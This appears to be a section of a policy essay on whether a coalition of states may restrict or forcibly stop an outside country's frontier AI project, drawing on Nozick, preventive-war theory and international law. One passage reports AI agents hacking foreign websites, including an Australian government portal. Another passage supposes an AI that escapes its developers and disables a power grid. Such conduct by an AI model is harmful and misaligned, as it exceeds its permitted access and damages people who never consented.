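Other people object to how the debate is conducted. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously, but they think extreme positions about superintelligence rest on weak analysis, which gets in the way of governing AI well. Politicians also disagree. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump called AI "almost completely good", though with some bad elements that need careful management (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

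The expert figures are informed opinions, since there are no past AI extinctions from which to calculate a rate, and the survey is three years old in a field that has changed a lot since. The figures are also about AI in general, whereas step 2 is about one country's project. To estimate that project's risk, we need to know how likely the country is to build the dangerous system. Suppose the danger comes from the first superintelligence, whoever builds it runs a 10 percent risk of killing everyone, and the holdout has a 1 percent chance of being first. The holdout's project then carries a one in 1,000 risk, the same as in the example. Each of these three assumptions is open to dispute, and if the holdout were a hundred times less likely to be first, the risk would also be a hundred times smaller.

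That chance would change once other countries stopped. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They add that nobody knows how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. If they are roughly right, a holdout with little chance of being first today could become the leader because everyone ahead of it had stopped. An agreement among the leading countries would then make the holdout's work more dangerous to everyone, even if the holdout changed nothing.

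There is firmer evidence that AI work in one country can affect another. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, an American company, hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal. Other laboratories then reported similar incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The intrusion in Australia was an actual effect on people abroad rather than an unrealised risk, and Australians had no vote on whether an American company should build or run the agents.

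But these incidents are weak evidence for step 2 as stated. They affected the people who own or use particular websites, not everyone. They also came from leading laboratories, at a time when there was no binding agreement to hold out from. The incidents don't show whether a holdout that refused inspections would have more accidents of this kind, or fewer because its AI systems were weaker and less able to break into anything.

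The evidence is therefore strongest for limited harms to particular countries and weakest for a catastrophe that would affect everyone. A coalition can fairly say that a one in 1,000 risk is plausible for an advanced project and would be very serious if real, but it cannot present that figure as established. A country whose systems had been hacked would have a solid complaint without having to claim that the whole world was in danger.

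### People who would have gained from the project

Limiting the holdout's project would affect people too. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would forgo useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments. The agreement would keep current AI applications available, so the capabilities forgone would be those that later systems might have had.

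Suppose the holdout's AI would have found a treatment that saved 200,000 lives a year worldwide. If the coalition stops the project, the patients who die for lack of the treatment are worse off than they would have been, so the ban has harmed them on the definition of harm that Bowen uses. On the illustrative figures, there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that the project would have been safe and harmed nobody, in which case only the ban would have done harm.

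The ban may still have been right, just as buying fire insurance can be sensible even in a year without a fire. If the chance of catastrophe were one in 1,000, a ten-year halt would avoid 8.2 million expected deaths, but 2 million people would die for lack of the missing treatment. If the chance were one in 10,000, the halt would avoid only 820,000 expected deaths and would cause more deaths than it prevented. Experts' estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten, so on this evidence alone, reasonable governments could support or oppose a halt.

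The calculation also depends on what happens during the ten years. If another developer found the treatment by a safer route, far fewer people would die because of the ban. If the holdout built the same system ten years later and it was no safer, the ban would only have postponed the risk. Scher and colleagues want a halt to last until researchers know how to build such systems safely, and most of the halt's value depends on whether researchers would use the time to learn how.

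People affected by the project would also have different reasons to support or oppose it. A woman with a one in ten chance of dying from the disease this year could sensibly accept a one in 1,000 risk for a good chance of the cure. A healthy child has little to gain from the treatment soon and would be risking a whole lifetime. If both had a say, they might well disagree about whether the project should go ahead.

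The patients have as much claim to be heard about the ban as people who fear the project have to be heard about the project. One could object that only harms count and that the patients would merely miss out on a benefit. But the coalition would be stopping someone else from helping them, which is more like holding back a lifeguard than deciding not to swim out oneself. The coalition may still have a good enough reason to do it.

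## Whether people at risk may forbid the activity

Suppose the holdout's project puts everyone in the world at risk, so that people abroad should have a say in it. The coalition wants to go further and stop the project, but a decision can deeply affect people without giving them a right to forbid it.

### Nozick's rejected suitors

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argues that a woman's suitors have no say in whom she marries, however much her choice affects them, though she may owe them some consideration. He takes the same view of the conductor Arturo Toscanini, whose orchestra depended on him for its income. Most of the musicians would have lost a good job if he had retired, but they had no right to vote on whether he did.

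For Nozick, whether a decision violates people's rights depends on how it affects them, not on how much. Killing a man or cutting off his arm violates his rights. A woman who turns down his marriage proposal may make him miserable for years, but she doesn't violate his rights. A state outside the agreement would like its AI development to be treated like her refusal. It uses its own computers, engineers and electricity, and it may argue that any effects abroad merely result from a country making its own choices.

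The coalition has a good reply. The suitors lose only a hoped-for marriage that the woman was always free to refuse, whereas people endangered by an AI project may lose their lives, which the holdout had no right to risk. If the woman chose a husband by shooting into a crowd of suitors and marrying a survivor, she could not reasonably call her choice a private matter.

This answers the holdout, but it raises a problem for the all-affected principle. On Nozick's view, other people have no say in a decision that lies within someone's rights, and they need no vote to object to one that violates their own rights, because it is already wrong. He doubts that many important decisions fall outside those two groups. Bowen's case of a sleeping woman whose housemate plays Russian roulette on her belongs to the second group. She is entitled to have him stop, not just to have him consult her. If five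 people shared the house, a vote of four to one in favour would not make the game acceptable.

Miklósi (2012), in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, makes a different objection to the principle. He criticizes the argument that the world needs some form of global democracy because countries' economies now affect each other so much. He thinks the argument leaves unclear what is wrong with affecting people who have no vote. Some such cases do seem wrong, but he attributes the wrong entirely to inequality rather than to exclusion from the decision. If an American tariff ruins the Colombian coffee grower, the trouble on a view like Miklósi's might be that the United States can do this to Colombia while Colombia can do nothing comparable in return. A vote in Washington would be one remedy, but fairer trade rules might be better.

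The holdout's project is wrong partly because it is unequal, since the 72 bystanders bear its risk and impose no such risk themselves. If every country ran an equally dangerous project, the inequality would disappear, but everyone would be in far more danger. So the danger itself must be a separate reason to object.

The coalition can therefore argue against the holdout without the all-affected principle. Governments, like people, have a duty not to expose others to serious danger without a good enough reason. If the project breaches that duty, the holdout should stop, and others may be entitled to make it stop. International law contains a related duty to prevent harm across borders, but the moral duty does not depend on it. This argument is simpler than the reversed argument. It is also stronger in one respect, because it could still protect a minority who did not want to take the risk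 even if most of the world voted for the project. The reversed argument would favour the project in that case.

### Who decides how much danger is too much

The weak point in this simpler argument is the word "serious". Nozick builds his theory on rights, so he needs to know how likely a harm must be before risking it violates someone's rights. He considers setting a limit on probability multiplied by harm. But in his tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the limit could hardly be higher than a penny's worth of expected harm. If a death counts as a loss of $1 million, a one in 100 million chance of killing someone would reach that limit, so many ordinary activities would be forbidden. Nozick admits he finds it hard to imagine a principled way for this tradition to draw the line.

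People tolerate risks partly because of what they get in return. Nozick points out that a railway may endanger a passer-by as much as a game of Russian roulette played with enough empty chambers. Society may allow the railway and forbid the game because railways are useful. But somebody has to judge whether they are useful enough to justify the danger. Without a government, nobody has the authority to make that judgement for everyone, and states are in much the same position.

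The duty not to endanger others does not settle how much danger is acceptable. The all-affected principle suggests that the people who would bear the danger should decide. A holdout that sets the limit alone may count only the 0.6 percent of expected deaths that would occur at home, while a coalition that sets it alone may choose a limit that its own laboratories happen to meet.

The same problem arises when several projects are each tolerable alone but not together. Nozick imagines many acts, each too safe to frighten anyone, that together create a real danger. Banning all of them would be stricter than necessary, but somebody must choose which may continue. If the world could accept the risk from two frontier AI projects but not from five, the duty not to endanger others would not determine which three should close.

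Charles Fried, whose proposal Nozick discusses, thought people would agree to let each other impose "normal" risks of death. A driver, for example, endangers pedestrians and in exchange accepts danger from other drivers. Nozick sees some unfairness even in that bargain, since a child who dies in an accident never gets to drive. The bargain fits the holdout's project much less well, because a bystander state with no AI industry gets nothing comparable for the risk it bears unless the holdout shares the benefits.

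### What the coalition would owe the holdout

Nozick also has a theory about outsiders who refuse to join. He imagines a place with no government, where most people pay one dominant protective association to guard them and settle their disputes. A few independents decline to join and enforce their own rights. When an independent thinks someone has robbed him, he finds and punishes that person, perhaps on poor evidence. Nozick starts from John Locke's view that nobody may force such people to join.

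If the association waited to punish an independent until after he had acted wrongly, he might already have killed an innocent client. Nozick therefore thinks that if a mistake is likely enough, even if it is not certain, the association may stop him until it has found out whether he is right. Similarly, the holdout need not join the agreement, but staying out does not entitle it to endanger the members' people. The comparison is a stronger argument for halting the project while inspectors check it than for banning it permanently.

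Nozick adds a rule about knowledge. If someone knows that an act would violate another person's rights unless some condition holds, he may not do it until he has put himself in the best feasible position to check the condition and has found that it holds. A developer that knows its system would kill people unless it was reliably controlled would have to establish that control first. This helps the coalition a great deal, because it puts the burden of proof on the holdout. But the rule applies to the coalition too. Bombing a laboratory violates people's rights unless the laboratory is dangerous enough to justify it, so the coalition would have to establish that danger before it attacked.

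In Nozick's account, everyone has the right to resist dangerous methods. The association claims no special authority, but it makes the final judgement because it is the only party strong enough to act on its own opinion against everyone else's. The holdout could make the same complaint about the coalition's laboratories, and would have the same right to stop them if it had the power. This fairly describes how enforcement often works, but it gives the holdout little reason to think the coalition's judgement is correct.

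The association must also compensate people for some of the bans it imposes. Nozick's example is an epileptic whom other people forbid to drive. He might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, and the ban puts him at a serious disadvantage in a society built around cars. The people made safer by the ban should compensate him for that disadvantage, minus what he saves by not running a car. If taxis cost him $6,000 a year and a car would have cost $4,000, they owe him $2,000 a year.

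But they owe nothing to someone whom they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a factory owner whose efficient new process endangers the neighbourhood. Nozick first suggests that this is because driving is a normal part of life and these activities are not. But Russian roulette is also a way of having fun, and the factory's process is also a way of earning a living, and both of those are normal. So he asks instead whether the ban leaves someone disadvantaged compared with the normal situation. A factory owner with other profitable options is not disadvantaged in this sense. If the dangerous process were his only way to earn a living, Nozick thinks that perhaps he should get compensation.

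Nozick says that people may have the right to impose a ban only if they pay those it restricts. This is his answer to the objection that it may seem odd to pay someone for a ban that one has every right to impose.

On this test, the holdout is mostly like the factory owner. Suppose, as before, that it expected its project to earn $100 billion. If the coalition's members have given up similar projects, losing that money puts the holdout at no disadvantage to them, and the coalition owes it nothing for lost profits. The holdout has a much better claim to compensation if the members keep advanced systems they built before the agreement and it has none, because the ban would then preserve their lead.

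Compensation need not be money. Nozick's association stops independents from punishing its clients, which leaves the independents with no protection against those clients. The association must therefore protect them, at a reduced price if they cannot afford the full one. The coalition could likewise give the holdout access to medical AI and enough computing power for its hospitals and universities. If the holdout wanted advanced AI to defend itself against a coalition member, the closest equivalent would be a coalition guarantee to restrain that member. The holdout's government would probably value this guarantee more than money, but it would also find it harder to believe than a promise of money.

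Nozick also limits what the holdout can charge. A blackmailer may ask only for what he gives up by keeping quiet, such as the money a newspaper would have paid him for the story. By the same reasoning, a government that started a dangerous AI project just to be paid to stop it would be entitled to almost nothing.

Having to compensate the people it restrains is a useful check on the coalition. If a ban would benefit its supporters less than it would disadvantage those people, Nozick expects the supporters to be unable or unwilling to pay, so the ban will not go ahead. Even if the whole $100 billion counted as a disadvantage, the coalition would gain by paying it to prevent a one in 1,000 risk of extinction, which costs the world $8.2 trillion. If the risk were one in a million, stopping the project would be worth only $8.2 billion, and a sensible coalition would let it continue.

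### From protest to force

Even if the coalition may forbid the project, it may not use every means of enforcing the ban. Its main options, from mildest to most severe, are protest, refusing to supply the project, sanctions, sabotage and military force. For each option, it has to consider how likely the danger is, who is responsible for the danger, whether a milder option would work, and whether the harm done is proportionate to the harm prevented.

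Nozick offers a formula for proportion in self-defence. Let *H* be the harm that an attacker threatens, and let *r* be his responsibility for it, from 0 for someone who cannot help what he is doing to 1 for someone fully responsible. The defender may inflict harm on him up to a limit of

*f*(*H*) + *r* × *H*

where *f*(*H*) is at least as large as *H* and grows with it. The second part comes out of the punishment that the attacker would otherwise deserve. If *f*(*H*) is 1.5 times *H*, for illustration, then against a threatened harm of 100 the limit is 150 for an attacker with no responsibility and 250 for a fully responsible one. The defender may still use no more force than necessary, and if only a greater amount would work, he has a duty to retreat. Nobody can retreat from a threat to the whole planet, so the formula gives little guidance in that case. It also covers only harm to the attacker,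 and most of the holdout's 50 million people have nothing to do with its AI project.

Protest needs very little justification. A government with reasonable grounds for concern may object, demand information and ask a state outside the agreement to stop. These steps harm no one, so the government need not first prove that a catastrophe is probable or decide who would be to blame for it.

Refusing to supply the project is not much harder to defend. A country that declines to sell its chips affects the buyer, but it normally has the right to decline, just as the woman in Nozick's example had the right to refuse her suitors. Nozick would probably say the same even if the holdout had relied on those chips for years. In another of his examples, people who have borrowed a bus for a year and organised their lives around it get no vote on whether the owner takes it back. But a chip company in a coalition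 country may want to sell, so a government that blocks the sale restricts the company as well as the holdout. Hospitals may also need the same chips. The coalition should therefore have some evidence that the project is dangerous, and should keep supplying harmless users where it can tell them apart.

Sanctions on other trade put pressure on a government by harming people outside the project. A rice farmer who loses his export market is not responsible for a data centre, and under a dictatorship he can do little about it. To justify these sanctions, the coalition would need evidence of danger that outsiders could check, and some reason to think that refusing to supply chips was not enough. It would also have to expect the sanctions to work, since otherwise they would harm the farmer without making anyone safer.

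Sabotage, such as a cyberattack that disables the data centre, is usually more hostile than broad sanctions, since it destroys property and may start a war, but it might harm fewer innocent people because it targets the project itself. States normally do it in secret, so nobody outside can check their reasons. The coalition would need strong grounds to believe that the project was close to producing a dangerous system and that no open measure would stop it in time. It would also need to be confident that the attack would not spread to a hospital or a power grid.

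Military force kills people, so it needs the strongest case on all four points. That case depends partly on how much risk remains after milder measures. Suppose the project began with a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, and losing its chip supply cut that to one in 5,000. An attack could then prevent at most 1.64 million expected deaths, rather than the 8.2 million expected at the original risk. If other developers would build the same system anyway, the attack would prevent even fewer.

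### Why preventive force is the hardest to defend

Force is easiest to justify against an attack that is already under way. Writers on war call force preemptive if the attack is imminent and preventive if it is expected only later. Bombing the holdout's laboratories would almost certainly be preventive. The holdout might have no plan to attack anyone, and the coalition would be killing people because of a forecast about what an AI system might do.

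Waiting improves the forecast but makes it harder to act. *The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane 2004) illustrates this with Nazi Germany. Britain and France had better reason to see Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but by 1939 the threat was harder to avert. Waiting could be an even bigger problem with AI, because the holdout could copy a finished system to other countries, and destroying its data centre would then achieve little.

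Force also moves risk from one group of people to another. Blum and Luban (2014), in *Unsatisfying Wars*, argue that when a state fights to make its own people safer, it puts others in greater danger, many of them innocent. They think every country has to live with some reasonable level of risk and may not endanger outsiders to get below it. Their main subject is when a war must end, but they see preventive war as the reverse problem of deciding how early a state may act.

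They suggest a rough consistency check. People who demand far stricter protection from foreign enemies than from crime, disease or environmental hazards are probably judging the risks irrationally, although some difference can be reasonable. By that standard, the coalition could hardly justify bombing the holdout over a one-in-10,000 risk while accepting the same risk from its own laboratories.

### Buchanan and Keohane's scheme

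Buchanan and Keohane think that preventive force can sometimes be justified, but only within institutions that hold governments to account. They wrote after the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, chiefly on the ground that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Nine months later, they noted, the United States had arguably failed to show either that the weapons existed or that there had been good reason to believe in them. Their scheme has five parts:

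1. A state that wants to use preventive force makes a contract with a diverse group of other states.
2. It presents its evidence to the UN Security Council and agrees in advance to an impartial review.
3. After the attack, the reviewers judge whether each side's earlier claims were accurate and whether the force was proportionate.
4. The side that proves wrong faces penalties, whether it supported the attack or opposed it.
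5. If the Security Council blocks the attack, the state may take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which has its own checks before and after.

If the review went against the attackers, they might have to pay compensation, and they would lose much of their control over any occupation. A powerful state might refuse to pay, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest that a third party hold its assets beforehand, as happened in the 1981 settlement between the United States and Iran. If the review vindicated the attackers, countries that had stayed out might have to help pay for reconstruction or enforce the peace, according to *Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta 2018).

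A permanent member of the Security Council could still try to veto an unfavourable review. Buchanan and Keohane adapt a solution from the law professor Thomas Franck. The Council could agree beforehand to treat votes on the review and its penalties as procedural. Procedural votes need nine members' support, and no member can veto them.

The scheme has some advantages for AI. A coalition that had to hand over a large deposit before bombing a laboratory would probably examine its evidence more carefully. Buchanan and Keohane also observe that governments at the World Trade Organization avoid legal arguments that others could later use against them. Similarly, a coalition member that argued for attacking dangerous AI laboratories would have to consider that others could use the same argument to justify attacking its own.

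But the review would be much harder. Inspectors in Iraq could look for weapons and report that there were none. If the coalition attacked because of a one in 1,000 risk, no inspection could show afterwards whether the risk had been one in 1,000 or one in a million. Reviewers could check only narrower claims, such as how much computing power the laboratory had and whether it had ignored its own safety tests.

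The penalties would also be lopsided. A coalition that attacked without good reason could still be penalised, but if states wrongly blocked an attack on a project that then killed everyone, nobody would be left to penalise them. If they blocked the attack and no disaster followed, that would not prove them right, since a disaster with a one in 1,000 chance usually doesn't happen.

### The critics

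In *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal*, Lee (2005) argues that Buchanan and Keohane's scheme lacks a moral foundation. In self-defence, an attacker is normally liable to force, meaning that the defender does not wrong him by using it. But a state that others only expect to attack has not attacked anyone yet. Lee argues that any defence of preventive force must explain how such a state could already be liable, and that Buchanan and Keohane do not. Lee adds that force is generally not a last resort against an attack that has not begun.

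The coalition can answer this better than most supporters of preventive war can. Banta reports that Buchanan later defended preventive force as a response to people who are "wrongfully imposing a dire risk". That description fits a dangerous AI project rather well, because the project could cause a catastrophe without anyone deciding to attack. If the work is dangerous, the holdout is already endangering people, so it could be liable for what it is doing now.

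The ministers who ordered the project may be liable, and perhaps the engineers who run it, but the families living near the laboratory are not. Lee points out that self-defence does not permit harming an innocent third party, who has not caused the attack.

One might reply that ordinary rules give way when extinction is possible. The philosopher Michael Walzer holds that a country facing an extreme threat, which he calls a "supreme emergency", may break the rules of war. Lee rejects a similar appeal to this idea for weapons of mass destruction, because Walzer applied it to how a country fights, not to whether it may start a war, and had a much larger threat in mind than those weapons pose. Human extinction would surely be a large enough threat, but the coalition would still have to show that it was likely enough, and Walzer's idea would not cover starting a war.

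Banta is more concerned with what happens after the attack. Earlier critics had warned that a rule allowing preventive war would cause too many wars, and that governments are bad at predicting how wars will go. Buchanan replied that these critics were assuming today's institutions, and that better ones might change governments' incentives. Banta tests this reply by imagining an Iraq war that meets the scheme's conditions. In it, there is good evidence of Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, few people suspect the United States of other motives, and the Bush administration accepts an independent review in advance.

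Banta finds that the aftermath would probably have been disastrous anyway. Research on occupations suggests that keeping order takes about 20 soldiers per 1,000 residents, which for Iraq meant over 500,000. The United States never had 200,000 there. A plan to send enough soldiers would have looked like conquest, but because the United States sent too few, Iraqis concluded that nobody was in charge. The scheme also would not have prevented bad decisions such as disbanding the Iraqi army, which put some 400,000 soldiers out of work. An estimated half a million Iraqis died in the real war, mostly because of the aftermath. Banta concludes that the scheme does too little to guard against harm on this scale.

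By the same rule, occupying the holdout would take a million soldiers. The coalition would presumably prefer to destroy one data centre and leave. Banta notes that the most articulate supporters of attacking Iran's nuclear sites also proposed limited strikes, but that most critics, and even some supporters, expected far more violence. A single strike would also leave the holdout with most of its expertise and a strong reason to rebuild in secret. Other governments might start hiding their projects too. According to Banta, one effect of the Iraq war was to give hostile states a stronger incentive to acquire weapons of mass destruction.

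Force could still be justified if the danger were great enough. Banta accepts that a war may be proportionate even if it does more harm than good, provided that every alternative would have been worse. A war that killed 500,000 people but removed a one in 1,000 chance that everyone dies would prevent about 16 times as many expected deaths as it caused. If the chance were one in 20,000, the war would cause more deaths than it could be expected to prevent. A government deciding whether to start that war would need to know which figure was closer to the truth, and at present nobody can tell it.

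## What international law allows against a non-member

Suppose the coalition's 120-member treaty bans every country from training an AI system above a certain size. The holdout would have no legal duty to obey. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. Under Article 35, the state must accept an obligation expressly and in writing, so silence is not enough. The treaty would not bind the holdout even if the other 192 states signed it.

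A treaty can make a non-member worse off without binding it. A holdout has no general right to buy chips, so the coalition's members can agree to stop selling to it unless they have promised otherwise in a trade agreement. Lawyers call such an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion. Separately from the treaty, the holdout may have obligations under customary law (the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it) and under decisions of the UN Security Council.

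An outsider can also affect what the members owe each other. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention sometimes allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks a likely example would be an outside state gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That seems debatable, since governments that expected holdouts from the start could hardly call one unforeseen. But if Finke is right, a holdout could give members a legal reason to leave the agreement.

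### The duty to prevent harm across borders

Customary law limits what a state may do at home. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted over the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible and required the smelter to stop causing such damage. In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, confirmed that states have a general duty to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other countries. This duty binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, so it already applies to a state outside an AI agreement.

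The International Law Commission (2001), a group of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly to develop and codify international law, gives the most detailed account of the duty. Its 19 articles cover lawful activities that risk significant harm to other countries. The articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly "took note" of them (Pemmaraju, 2023), and the Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. They therefore bind states only where they describe customary law, and some of their procedures probably go further than custom does.

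The articles' definition of risk supports the case against a non-member fairly well. It covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The test is the combined effect of probability and size, as in the ethics of imposing risk. A one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone would surely qualify if the figure were right. A government cannot avoid the articles by failing to look for risks, because the International Law Commission asks what a properly informed observer would have recognised. An activity that began safely can also become risky later. The Commission gives the example of a reservoir weakened by an earthquake. Similarly, an AI project might come under the articles once researchers found that its training method produced systems nobody could control.

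But the articles apply only to harm from an activity's "physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude damage from economic and monetary policy, so a bystander whose workers lost their jobs to the holdout's AI could not complain under the articles. It also excluded harm that depends on a later policy decision. The articles cover a weapons stockpile because it may blow up by accident, but not because a government may one day fire the weapons.

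An AI system that escaped its developers and shut down a foreign power grid looks more like the accidental explosion. But the holdout's lawyers could argue that the Commission meant consequences that follow from the laws of nature, such as fumes and floods, whereas software does damage through foreign computers that people chose to connect. The Commission did not discuss software, so either side could make a reasonable case.

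The duty would require the holdout to make the effort expected of a good government, which includes passing laws, requiring permits, supervising private companies and keeping up with the science. The more dangerous the activity, the more care it would owe. If a disaster happened despite that care, the holdout would not have broken the duty. But in a dispute over whether it had taken enough care, it would carry more of the burden of proof than the states complaining.

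In practice, the holdout would assess the danger to other countries before authorising the project. If it found a significant risk, it would notify the threatened states, send them the technical information behind the assessment, and wait up to six months for their replies. Any of them could then ask for talks about precautions. If the holdout sent no notice, a state with reasonable, documented grounds for concern could demand one, and the holdout would have to document its reasons for refusing. That state could also ask the holdout to suspend the project for a reasonable period, where appropriate, while they talked.

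If the talks failed, the holdout could go ahead. The Commission refused to give threatened states a veto because the activity is lawful and may matter a lot to the economy of the state pursuing it. It also cited the Lake Lanoux arbitration between France and Spain, where the tribunal noted that a threatened state might paralyse talks in bad faith. The holdout would still have to take other states' interests into account. If it neglected its precautions, it would be responsible for the neglect, but that would not by itself make the project illegal.

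A right to notice may achieve little. In 2010 the ICJ held that Uruguay had broken its duty, under a river treaty, to notify Argentina properly before authorising two pulp mills beside their shared river. One mill was already running, and the Court allowed it to continue because Argentina had not proved that it was polluting the river unlawfully.

Every threatened state has the same right to notice and talks, so the 72 bystanders would have it as well as the coalition's 120 members. Any of these states could also use it against a member that did dangerous work of its own. The International Law Commission adds that it may be unreasonable to hold a state to a much stricter standard than the threatened states apply at home, so a coalition with lax rules for its own laboratories would have a weak case for demanding strict ones elsewhere. The Commission also thinks that threatened states can reasonably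 expect better precautions if they help pay for them.

### France and the test-ban treaty

The best-known case about a dangerous activity by a state outside a treaty concerns French nuclear tests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and most other states soon joined the treaty. France did not join, and from 1966 it exploded bombs in the air over French Polynesia. Some of the radioactive dust reached Australia and New Zealand, thousands of kilometres away.

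On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the ICJ. They could not accuse France of breaking a treaty it had never joined. Australia argued instead that every country had a right to be free of atmospheric nuclear tests by anyone, a right that would have to come from customary law. It also argued that fallout on its territory violated its sovereignty and that the tests interfered with ships and aircraft on the high seas.

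Australia's complaint about sovereignty comes closest to the all-affected principle. Australia claimed the right to decide for itself whether its people should be exposed to artificial radiation. On that view, France wronged Australia by taking the decision away from it, even if the fallout never made anyone ill. France maintained that the fallout was negligible and posed no danger to health, according to Quimbee's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)*, a case summary for law students. Australia's record did not help its case, since it had earlier approved of British and American atmospheric tests and taken part in them, according to a note in Bishop's digest of the judgment.

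France said the Court plainly had no jurisdiction and did not appear at the hearings. According to the overview in the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)*, the judges ordered interim measures on 22 June 1973, under which France was to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia or New Zealand until they had decided the case. France tested again that summer and the next. In 1974 its president and ministers publicly announced that it would hold no more atmospheric tests after that year's series.

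In the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that France's statements were legally binding, that Australia had therefore got what it wanted, and that its claim "no longer had any object". New Zealand's case ended the same way on the same day. So France gave up atmospheric testing without the Court ruling that the tests were illegal, or even that it had the power to judge them.

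Four of the six dissenting judges argued in *Joint Dissenting Opinion* (Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues, 1974) that there was still a dispute to decide and that the majority had skipped the crucial questions of jurisdiction and admissibility. Australia had asked for a judgment that the tests were unlawful, and a promise to stop them does not settle whether they were. The dissenters were surely right about this, but the majority did get the tests stopped, and a judgment against a government that had already ignored one order might not have stopped them.

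The Court also left open whether any state may sue on behalf of all, in what lawyers call an *actio popularis*. In 1966 it had rejected a suit by Ethiopia and Liberia against South Africa over its rule in South West Africa, now Namibia, because neither applicant had a legal interest of its own. *Public Interests in the International Court of Justice* quotes the dissent by Judge Jessup, who accepted that there was no general right to bring such suits but argued that the law sometimes lets states sue without having suffered individually. Four years later, in a case about a bankrupt power company, the Court said that states owe some duties to the whole international community, such as the duty not to commit genocide. In the Nuclear Tests cases, the Court could have decided whether these duties include a duty not to endanger everyone. The four dissenters thought the question was at least worth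 arguing in court.

France later moved its tests underground, and when it announced a final series in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case. A large majority refused, reasoning that the 1974 judgment had been about tests in the atmosphere. Judge Weeramantry dissented, asking whether the judges in 1974 had been concerned with the contamination itself or only with the way it reached New Zealand (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry*, 1995). A similar problem could easily arise with AI. If the holdout promised to stop large training runs and then built the same system with several smaller ones, it could claim to have kept its word.

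### The climate opinion of July 2025

The ICJ returned to some of these questions on 23 July 2025, in an advisory opinion the General Assembly had requested on states' legal obligations on climate change. Such opinions are not binding, but governments and courts give them a lot of weight, and this one was unanimous. The court held that states owe every other state a customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm from greenhouse gases. Any state, even one that has suffered no special damage, may therefore complain of a breach and demand that it stop.

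That largely answers the question from 1974. On this view, all states have standing, though only injured states may claim compensation for themselves. But a state with standing may still have no court to go to, because the ICJ can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction in some form. In 2014 the Marshall Islands tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states over disarmament, but six of the cases never started because those states had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. The holdout could avoid a lawsuit in the same way.

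The Court also said that states outside the climate treaties have the same customary duties as other states. If a non-member cooperates with the treaty members as fully as a member would, that may sometimes count as fulfilling those duties. A non-member that does not cooperate in this way bears the full burden of showing that its policies fulfill them.

A rule like this for AI would make it much harder for a state to stay outside the agreement. Its government could still decline to sign, but it would have to show in some other way that it was taking proper care, whereas members could point to their compliance.

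The rule may not transfer so easily to AI. Nearly every state has joined the UN's climate convention, so the climate treaties are good evidence of what states generally think proper care requires. An agreement among 120 states would be much weaker evidence, especially if the 73 outside it included countries with leading AI companies. Governments also accept the UN climate panel's reports as the best summary of the science, but there is no equivalent for AI that most governments accept as settling how great the danger is. Finally, the Court was discussing the environment. Some AI disasters would damage it, but showing that states owe everyone a duty about AI in general would require a further argument.

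### Four ways of treating outsiders

The United Nations had only 51 members in 1945. Under Article 2(6) of its Charter, the UN "shall ensure" that non-members follow its principles so far as this is necessary for peace and security. Lawyers have disagreed ever since about whether the clause binds those states, which had not agreed to the Charter, or only instructs the UN. When the Security Council imposed sanctions on Southern Rhodesia in the 1960s, it called on non-members to join in. Switzerland, which did not become a member until 2002, replied that it had no legal duty to do so, but it took its own steps to stop traders from using Switzerland to get round the sanctions.

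Article 2(6) matters little now because nearly every state has joined the UN, including all 73 outside the coalition in the example. The Security Council can bind these states directly, since UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions. It did so in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. These duties apply even to states that have refused to join the treaties on those weapons. India, which was not on the Council at the time, complained that the Council's fifteen members were making laws for everyone.

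Security Council Resolution 1540 is probably the closest precedent for a worldwide AI rule that binds states without their signatures. However, its main ban covers only groups that act without the lawful authority of any state. If the Council copied that wording for AI, the ban would not cover the holdout government's own project or a company it had licensed. The resolution also did not require any nuclear-armed state to disarm. A stricter text would need nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. The Council might well adopt one against a mid-sized holdout with no powerful allies, but it could not do so against a permanent member willing to veto it.

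The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, needs no vote in the Security Council because it works through trade. Its parties may not trade the chemicals it controls with non-members, or import from them certain products that contain those chemicals, such as refrigerators. This removed much of the advantage of staying out, since a country could not take over the business its competitors had given up. Poorer countries also got more time to comply and, from 1990, money to help them. In 2009 the protocol became one of the first two UN environmental treaties that every state had joined, although nobody can say how much of this was due to the trade limits, the money or cheap substitutes for the chemicals.

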